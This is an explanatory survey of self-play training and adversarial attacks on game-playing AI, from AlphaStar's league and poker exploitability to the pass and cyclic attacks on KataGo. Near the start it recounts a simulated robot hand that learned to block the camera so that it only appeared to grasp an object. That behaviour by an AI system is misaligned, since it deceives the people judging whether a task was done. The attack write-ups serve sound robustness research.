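Agents sometimes learned better from human judgement than from the game score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car and so rarely earns points. Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which made the game easier to learn. Their agent beat one trained on the score with a similar learning algorithm.

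Researchers soon moved on from Atari to training language models on the same kind of comparisons, usually without a game score to check the reward model against. Such training had already gone wrong in an experiment from Christiano and colleagues' project. Dharna and colleagues recount that a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it through a single camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More judgements from the same viewpoint would have rewarded the same trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

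## Large-scale self-play in Go, StarCraft, Dota and poker, 2016 to 2026

From 2016 on, self-play programs beat champions in Go and reached the top level in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and poker. Most of them still misjudged certain positions or lost to certain tactics. Some developers relied on more self-play to correct this. Others trained opponents specifically to find the weaknesses. Poker programs began to recompute their strategy during each hand.

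### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then from self-play, and its value network estimated its chance of winning from any position. It won the first three games. In the fourth, AlphaGo answered Lee's unexpected move 78 with a mistake. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying the value network's output was about 70% at move 79. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87, and AlphaGo later resigned.

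Lee's famous move probably should not have worked. Uberdude (2018), in the forum discussion *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move"*, noted that a correct reply would have refuted it. AlphaGo's high estimate of its winning chances may therefore have been reasonable until it replied. The estimate then stayed high for several more moves even though AlphaGo searched ahead before each move, much as Rybka had kept misjudging blocked positions.

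David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, called such lasting errors "delusions". Before the match, his team had found that AlphaGo developed one in about a fifth of its games. Silver says in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, that the team collected 100 positions where delusions occurred and that AlphaZero, after enough self-play, judged all of them correctly without special training on them. When the team started again from new random weights, the program corrected the same errors in roughly the same order.

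Silver's explanation is that a program that overrates a position during self-play will steer towards it, lose, and learn to score it lower. But this works only if its opponent, a copy with the same evaluation function, can find the winning reply. The team also already knew about the errors in the 100 positions, so those positions could not show how many other errors remained. KataGo, which learned in a similar way, later lost to opponents trained specifically to beat it.

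### Cycles and mixtures of past versions

A program that trains only against its latest copy can also forget how to beat earlier copies and cycle through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids this by making each new version a best response to an equal mixture of all earlier versions. Suppose the first version plays rock and the second plays paper. Against an equal mixture of the two, paper earns an average of half a point per round, scissors earns nothing and rock loses half a point, so the third version also plays paper. The mixture is now one-third rock and two-thirds paper, and paper and scissors do equally well against it. If the learner switches whenever two moves tie like this, the next three versions play scissors, the following three play rock, and the three after that play paper.

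After 12 versions, the mixture contains four that play rock, five that play paper and three that play scissors. Always playing scissors against it wins 5/12 of the rounds and loses 4/12. That gains 1/12 of a point per round, and no other reply does better. With this rule for ties, the exploitability after *n* versions is 1/*n*, so it shrinks towards zero.

The latest version still plays only one option and has an exploitability of 1. To benefit from the method, a player has to choose at random among the old versions or train a network to imitate their average.

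Averaging the original cycle would also give equal thirds, but that mixture is unexploitable only because all wins count the same. If a win with rock were worth two points, the cycle would still run rock, paper, scissors and average to equal thirds, but the unexploitable mixture would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Always playing rock against equal thirds would then earn an average of a third of a point per round, however long the cycle continued.

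Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, cite a proof that the mixture of strategies in fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium, neither player is exploitable. But the proof requires accurate best responses at every step, and in a large game a learner can only approximate them.

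### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gather resources, build bases and command armies, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Many strategies beat one another in cycles. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in this game, so Vinyals and colleagues created a league in which some agents trained only to expose the weaknesses of others.

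They first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then used these networks to create twelve learning agents, four for each race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as further opponents, and after 44 days the league contained almost 900 of them.

The main agents were the ones that would eventually play against people. They played 35% of their training games against the latest main agents, 50% against frozen copies from the whole league, and 15% against past main exploiters and old opponents that they could no longer beat. They never restarted their training.

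Choosing frozen opponents with equal probability would have wasted many games on opponents the agent always beat. It would also have given the agent little training against a successful new exploit, since one opponent among 900 would appear in about 0.1% of games. The system therefore estimated the agent's probability *x* of beating each opponent, and usually chose opponents in proportion to (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where a larger *p* puts more weight on the hardest ones. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, it used *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows how often each rule would choose each of three opponents, with *p* = 2.

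| Agent's chance of winning | Equal choice | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games against them could also practise on their earlier versions. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reached a time limit, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the original imitation network. The exploiter then looked for a weakness again.

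League exploiters played against frozen copies from the whole league to find strategies that no member could beat. The league saved a copy of a league exploiter when the exploiter beat every member more than 70% of the time or reached a time limit. The exploiter then had a 25% chance of being reset to the imitation network.

AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Oriol Vinyals credited this to reinforcement learning in general but especially to exploiters, which attacked imperfect walls.

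### How much the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of their method in shorter runs, with Protoss against Protoss on one map. They first trained main agents without any exploiters and varied how the agents chose their opponents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
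|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Latest version and hard past versions, half each | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest version produced nearly the highest rating, but these agents tended to lose to at least one of their predecessors. Mixing in past versions added only 21 rating points but made the agents much less likely to lose to earlier versions. Someone looking only at a rating based on average results could easily have missed this difference.

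Vinyals and colleagues then added exploiters to the best of these methods. The rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. By the paper's rating formula, an agent at 1,824 should beat one at 1,540 about two-thirds of the time. They also compared whole leagues, using the mixture of each league's members that was hardest to exploit. The scores were 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

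These ratings may somewhat favour the full league, because the test opponents included early agents from a full league run. Twenty of those agents were league exploiters, and agents trained with exploiters had practised against similar opponents.

Human data made an even larger difference. Without it, the agent's rating in this test was 149, compared with 603 for the game's strongest built-in bot and 936 for an agent that only imitated people. Self-play in these short runs therefore improved on a wide range of human strategies, and would have been unlikely to discover many of them by itself.

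The final AlphaStar agents played people anonymously on the public server Battle.net and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and rarely had a chance to study it.

Even so, some players in Grandmaster, the top league, easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, as Huang, Wu and colleagues found when they examined the published games for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. One such strategy was the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons near the opponent's base at the start of the game. AlphaStar seldom scouted effectively, so it often failed to detect what its opponent was building.

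Huang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, also found a possible reason why the league had missed such weaknesses. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's training, its exploiters gradually became unable to beat the main agent or the league. In the original project, Vinyals and colleagues had interpreted their main exploiters' declining results as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But an exploiter can also fail because it can't find a weakness that exists. The main agents' improving results against 17 separately trained test strategies were some independent evidence of robustness, though only against similar strategies.

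Tencent addressed this by assigning some exploiters a particular strategy. One group refined strategies that the main agent already won with often, while another tried strategies that the main agent carried out poorly. With this change and better scouting, the new agent won 35 of 65 games against four professional players, including 32 of 60 in three 20-game series. These series were a harder test than isolated anonymous games because the professionals could adapt from one game to the next.

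### OpenAI's Dota bots

Dota 2 is normally a game between two teams of five, each trying to destroy the other's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps advance along three lanes guarded by towers. OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played one-on-one and learned mainly through self-play. In August 2017 it beat several leading professionals, including Sumail, who called it unbeatable.

By then another professional, Pajkatt, had already beaten an earlier version of the bot with an unusual early purchase, a magic wand. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), he drew the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself. The bot was usually good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand because OpenAI had limited it to a fixed list of purchases in training. OpenAI then added the wand to the list.

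Two days later, a new version was losing a lot of health at the start of its games. It turned out to be luring copies of itself into attacking too aggressively. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter this tactic, because both sides could try it. Self-play could not have taught the bot about an early wand while the list excluded that item.

OpenAI then invited players at an event to beat the bot by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Three methods worked:

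- Players repeatedly lured newly arrived creeps into chasing them around the map. Dozens of creeps joined the chase, and the bot eventually lost its tower.
- They bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, which let them score a quick kill. They then needed only one more.
- A few very skilled players killed the bot at once by landing three to five difficult spells in a short time.

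The first two relied on situations unlike those in training. The third depended more on skill, so it is weaker evidence of a blind spot.

For the full game, OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which played about 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against past versions. It beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI said it had known the one-on-one bot was exploitable but did not know how exploitable Five was, so it opened Five to the public for four days to find out.

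Packt Hub reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games, and excluding those, the win rate was still 99.0%. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off learning, so everyone faced the same opponent.

One team won ten games in a row against the bots, nearly a quarter of all the human victories. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team consistently used split-pushing, in which players attack in separate places instead of together. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would almost never win ten in a row. Even if this team was much stronger than average, its streak suggests that the bots had a weakness players could exploit repeatedly. The weakness was not apparent from the bots' 99% win rate because most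 teams either did not know the strategy or could not carry it out.

### Measuring exploitability in poker

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two hidden cards, share up to five public ones and can bet any amount up to all their chips. The full game is far too large to solve in advance, so leading programs solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then used the resulting strategy in the real game.

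A common method for solving the simplified game was counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. After each round of play, the program calculates how much better each alternative action would have done. This difference is called the action's regret, and the program then chooses actions with high regret more often. As in fictitious play, the average strategy over all rounds converges to an equilibrium. But this equilibrium is for the simplified game, which leaves out some of the bets and distinctions between hands that opponents can make in the real game.

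In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested how much this mattered with a method called local best response. It uses the program's strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, given the program's actions so far. It then estimates how much it would win with each action available to it, assuming neither player bets again, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

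Local best response is very short-sighted, and a true best response, which would plan its later bets, must win at least as much. The winnings of local best response therefore set a minimum for the program's exploitability, apart from the luck of the cards.

Local best response won more than three big blinds per hand against leading programs. (The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets, and the small blind is half of it.) A player who folds every hand loses an average of only 0.75 big blinds per hand, because the two players take turns paying the blinds. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by doing this. They had done well in competitions because the other entrants, unlike local best response, did not have access to their strategies and did not look for these errors.

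The theory worked when programs could apply it to the real game. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used a version of regret minimisation on the smaller game of limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of bets. They found a strategy that no opponent could beat by as much as a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average.

Newer no-limit programs came closer to this by doing more calculation during the game. DeepStack (2017) re-solved its current situation at every decision, looking a limited distance ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what followed. Local best response, which had beaten earlier programs by enormous margins, could not beat DeepStack, though this does not prove that DeepStack was unexploitable.

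Libratus (2017) also recalculated its strategy when an opponent made a bet outside its simplified game. During a 20-day match against four leading professionals, which it won decisively, it worked out overnight how to respond to the bet sizes they had used most often to probe for gaps. The professionals exposed weaknesses in its strategy, as AlphaStar's exploiters did for AlphaStar, but Libratus could fix them by calculating an equilibrium.

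### Hanabi and unfamiliar partners

The guarantees for poker depend on its being a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, every equilibrium strategy ensures the same minimum average result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one a program learns. In a cooperative game the choice can matter a great deal, because the players have to learn the same equilibrium.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to lay out five colours of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited number of hints. Copies of a program can develop a private code during self-play. A hint about red, for example, might come to mean that the partner should play their newest card.

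In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hengyuan Hu and colleagues tested agents from a leading self-play method. The agents scored about 24 points with their training partners but averaged about 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. Each agent relied on a code that its new partner did not know, though neither was trying to exploit the other.

Hu and colleagues use a simpler game to explain the problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and always get 1 point. But two agents trained separately that have each settled on one of the nine will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one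 that both can tell apart from the rest.

Their solution, other-play, randomly relabels equivalent features for one partner during training. In Hanabi these features are the colours, so red to one player may be blue to the other. A code that depends on a particular colour then fails in training, so the agents have to find conventions that still work when the colours change. Other-play, combined with an extra task in which agents predict facts about their own cards, raised the score between separately trained agents to about 22.

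More self-play alone would not have rewarded the original agents for changing their codes, which were already nearly perfect for the partners they trained with. Their score of 24 did not measure how well they would play with anyone else.

### When plain self-play was enough

Recent work suggests that strong play in a complicated competitive game may not require a league like AlphaStar's. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game simpler than StarCraft, in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's general. As in StarCraft, each player sees only the area around their own territory.

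The agent started from random weights, had no human games to imitate, and played only against its current copy. Its only reward was 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained agent almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so early games started with the generals close together, and the distance grew as the agent improved. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

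The finished agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months without further learning. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These results are better evidence than a short exhibition match. The strongest player met the same fixed agent 256 times, so he had far more chance to find a repeatable weakness than AlphaStar's anonymous opponents had. But people may overlook a strategy that a program trained only to beat this agent would find.

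Two features of the training may have reduced the risk of cycling. The first is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping some probability on many moves. In rock-paper-scissors, it would discourage the agent from switching completely to paper and push it back towards playing each move equally often. Too large a bonus would make the agent play too randomly in games where some moves are better than others, so Straka and colleagues reduced it as training went on.

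The second is that the deployed agent used a running average of its network's weights over roughly the last thousand training steps. After the early stages of training, this averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint in all three large runs. Its average lead was 65 rating points, equivalent to winning about 59% of the time. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer plays against. The averaging resembles the mixture in fictitious play, although averaging the weights of networks is not the same as choosing among them at random.

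An earlier Generals.io bot, trained by self-play with only a win-or-loss reward, reportedly developed an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. After its developers added rewards for progress, the resulting agent won 71.9% of its games against the one without them. The 2026 agent succeeded without such rewards, but it also had a different network and far more training, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

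Evidence from other games also supports simpler methods. Straka and colleagues cite a study by Max Rudolph and colleagues that used standard hidden-information games small enough to measure exploitability directly. Carefully tuned learners with a simple regulariser, a term that restrains the policy much as the entropy bonus does, were no more exploitable than learners trained with more elaborate game-theoretic methods. Samuel Sokota and colleagues then used a single learner of this kind to reach superhuman play in Stratego, a much larger board game with hidden pieces.

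## Opponents trained to beat one fixed program, 2019 to 2026

Most people who played AlphaStar or OpenAI Five had only a few games to find a weakness, but a learning program can search for one over millions of games. Researchers freeze the program they want to test, called the victim, so that it stops learning, then train a new agent, called the adversary, to beat it.

Training the adversary is in effect a search for a best response to the victim. The adversary is rewarded for beating the victim and need not play well against anyone else. In self-play the victim would keep learning too, so a trick that beat only one version of it would soon stop working. AlphaStar's exploiters trained in much the same way, but the main agents then learned from playing against them.

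### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. They trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary could see what the victim did but had no access to the victim's network.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker from the original self-play training won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either.

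In sumo wrestling a player loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the best ordinary opponents did.

To test whether the odd postures caused these wins, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the runner's information about the opponent's body with fixed values from a typical starting position.

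| Runner | Losses to the ordinary blocker | Losses to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

When the runner could not see, it did worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost always beat the adversary. The adversary's body was just as much in the way whether or not the runner could see, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

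The adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the victim's play. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the running and sumo games, though they won 30% to 50% of some penalty shootouts.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay where the runner would trip over it, which is closer to real blocking.

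### First attacks on Go programs

These robots were not experts at anything, so their failures were weak evidence about strong programs. Go was a harder test. Two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Either player may pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

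Timbers and colleagues trained their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go, then trained an adversary against each. The adversary searched ahead, using the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. In chess, it learned to beat an early version trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. This is weak evidence that the later versions were sound, because Timbers and colleagues believe the adversary, which started from random play, never found a first win to learn from.

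In Go, the adversary learned to beat the victim no matter how much the victim searched, although the exploit took longer to find when the victim searched more. It did not pass until the board was nearly full. The victim's network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined what would happen after a pass. When the search finally did, the network wrongly predicted a certain win, so the victim passed and lost. The computer scoring left the adversary's dead stones (those that could not escape capture) on the board. Human players would have removed them before scoring, and the victim would have won.

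A later version of the paper reported win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the version with search played at a level somewhere between the world's 300th-best player and slightly better than any human.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues altered the board directly by adding one or two stones where these changed neither the best move nor the likely winner. In one example, KataGo switched to a different move despite searching 50 positions. The method succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks alone and more than 58% of the time against programs with 50 simulations per move.

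No player could carry out this attack in a game. As Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker who could choose the victim's moves could make it resign. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so an added stone may look like a poor move that KataGo has just made. The experiment shows that the program's judgement can depend on irrelevant stones, but it does not show whether an opponent could create such positions by legal play.

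### How the attack on KataGo worked

Wang and colleagues tried to win whole games under the rules against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, or days of work by one V100 graphics processor. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. They estimated that KataGo played like a weak professional when it did no search, and better than any human when it used 128 visits.

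The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not read its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. They gave the adversary a much smaller network, which needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position. They started it from random weights so that it would learn to exploit weaknesses instead of building on KataGo's style. They trained it only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

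AlphaZero-style programs use their own network to predict both sides' moves, which makes sense when they play copies of themselves. The adversary instead used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's replies. This took little compute, but it left out KataGo's search and so modeled the victim as weaker than it was. A more accurate version ran KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's search. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, that would have taken about 4,096 times as much compute, so most of the experiments used the simpler version.

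An untrained adversary that plays only KataGo loses nearly every game and learns little. Timbers and colleagues seem to have had the same problem in chess. KataGo's developers had published its earlier versions, so the adversary could start against a weaker one and move to the next when it won more than half its games. For their second attack, Wang and colleagues then increased the final version's search in steps from none to 131,072 visits, mostly requiring a 75% win rate at each step.

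The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's total. The second took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14%, which is probably an overestimate because the figure for KataGo is a lower bound. The second adversary played about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but much of its computation went into running KataGo with deep search. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

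### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo running without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

The games used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go. Under these rules, an empty area normally counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary therefore got points for the empty space in its corner. KataGo's much larger area contained scattered adversary stones, so KataGo got no points for the empty space around them.

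KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted a win by an average of 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

Much cruder opponents could exploit the same habit. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win.

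Critics called the test unfair because KataGo had passed sensibly, as a person would, and lost only because of the scoring rules. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. Wang and colleagues replied that they had told KataGo which rules applied and had switched off its options for human-style play. No other rule set was more common in its training. KataGo's creator, David Wu, independently confirmed the vulnerability.

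The reply establishes that KataGo failed at the game it was given to play, but its mistake was narrow. It correctly evaluated who dominated the board but stopped playing too early, and a little search usually corrected this. At eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An adversary that accurately predicted KataGo's search still won 88% of games at eight visits, but only 8% at 16.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside territory that it would keep even if it never moved again. The patched program was about as strong as the original and won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

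### The cyclic attack

The second adversary also plays badly for most of the game. Wang and colleagues describe one game in which KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary, playing White, began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it.

From move 74, White slowly placed stones around the outside of the black stones. The result was a small white group inside a ring of black stones, with a looser ring of white stones around both. The black ring was a single group that looped back to join itself, which is where the name "cyclic attack" comes from.

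Like any other group, the ring is lost if White can fill all its liberties. Suppose it has four liberties left and no way to gain more, while every white group around it has at least six. White needs four moves to capture the ring and Black needs at least six to capture any of those groups, so White wins the race whoever moves first. To survive, Black must act earlier, by capturing some of the outer white stones while they are weak or by connecting the ring to black stones beyond them.

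Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with a single move and won the game by a wide margin, but it played elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the move. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

In the games it lost this way, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Because the ring is so large, the final margins are extreme. The attackers' web page *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

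Earlier in training, the adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large group, not always a ring, that was about to run out of liberties. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because the capture was few enough moves away for the search to find. Later, the adversary learned to build rings that would be captured more moves later.

### How much search helped

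The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these tests.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The games against the original program show that the adversary was not exploiting the patch. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, did exploit the patch. It beat the patched program by creating positions where KataGo needed to pass and could not, but it lost to the original program.

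KataGo still lost most of its games against the adversary when it used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. It lost less often with more search, but 50 games are too few to show that ten million visits worked better than one million.

The adversary adapted to deeper search by setting traps further ahead. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, looked at ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary and found KataGo's last chance to win in each. KataGo had missed these chances when searching with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

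In those earlier games, KataGo's last chance came on average 6.4 moves before the ring's capture. In the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Beginners, experts and other programs

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat both adversaries. According to the attackers' page *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each game. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. In these games it still predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo, and it may have lost a few games as a result.

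KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary, forming a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. A rating system based on the assumption that anyone who beats strong players is strong would badly overrate the adversary.

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost never let a top human player lose. KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each lost to him when using 100,000 visits.

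The adversary had less success against other programs. It had never trained against them, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that Wang and colleagues considered superhuman, where an ordinary novice would expect to win none.

These programs shared KataGo's weakness. In the comments on the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged positions with such rings when he tested them. Human players have since also used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt.

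### How serious the weakness is

KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn during these games, whereas a person who lost a huge group this way would probably watch for the next attempt. Most programs that people use are also frozen. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training doesn't introduce new faults. A frozen copy to practise on mattered mainly for discovering the attack, which took about a million games. Pelrine beat Leela Zero without needing that many games against it. KataGo's developers later trained it on such positions, and it learned to resist the original adversary but not a retrained one.

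One commenter on the essay thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, since a program had found the strategy using a substantial fraction of the computation it took to train KataGo. The essayist replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. KataGo's evaluation of the rings was wrong regardless of who deserves the credit.

The positions are also rare in ordinary play. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its overall win rate would drop by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in normal matches. This rarity helps explain how the flaw went unexploited for years, but it gives little protection against an opponent who deliberately builds a ring in every game.

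The cyclic attack works from many different positions and against several programs, and people can learn it and use it without being better than KataGo at Go in general. This makes it more informative than a single winning line of play, which exists against every imperfect Go program. If a program always plays the same way, anyone who finds one game it loses can beat it again by repeating the moves. The attack doesn't change KataGo's average strength, and players can still use the program to analyse ordinary games.

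Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to attack, and Timbers and colleagues had much less success in chess. Their chess adversary seems to have failed because it never got a first win, so a gradual curriculum like the one used against KataGo would be a fairer test.

### Adversaries in cooperative games

In Go, whatever hurts the victim helps the adversary. In a cooperative game, the two share a score, so an adversary trained to lower the victim's score can do so by not cooperating. Researchers learn nothing about the victim from this, because no program could score well with such a partner.

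*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have.

A small game, similar to their example, shows the difference between an unrestricted adversary and a rational one. The victim and the adversary each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The adversary can also walk away, which gives both −1. If the victim always goes left, an unrestricted adversary walks away, and nothing the victim could learn would help. A rational adversary can't do this, because walking away is never the best reply to anything. It can go right, since that is the best reply to a partner who goes right. The victim then scores 0 and can improve by going right more often.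 If it learns to choose each side half the time, it averages 0.5 with any rational partner.

Checking every possible partner would be impossible in a larger game, so Lauffer and colleagues train an extra agent, the manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and tries only to get a high score there. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the habits the adversary learns from it will work badly with the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

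They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The victim had learned to pass the other cook clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Both habits are reasonable, and each works with a partner who shares it, like the private codes that Hanabi programs developed in self-play.

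In a coin-collecting game, unrestricted adversaries reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting nothing, so the scores did not show which victims were robust. One kind of rational adversary looked for behaviour that another agent could work with but the victim could not. Paired with this adversary, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.16, while one trained against rational adversaries scored 0.84.

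### Attacks that change the situation

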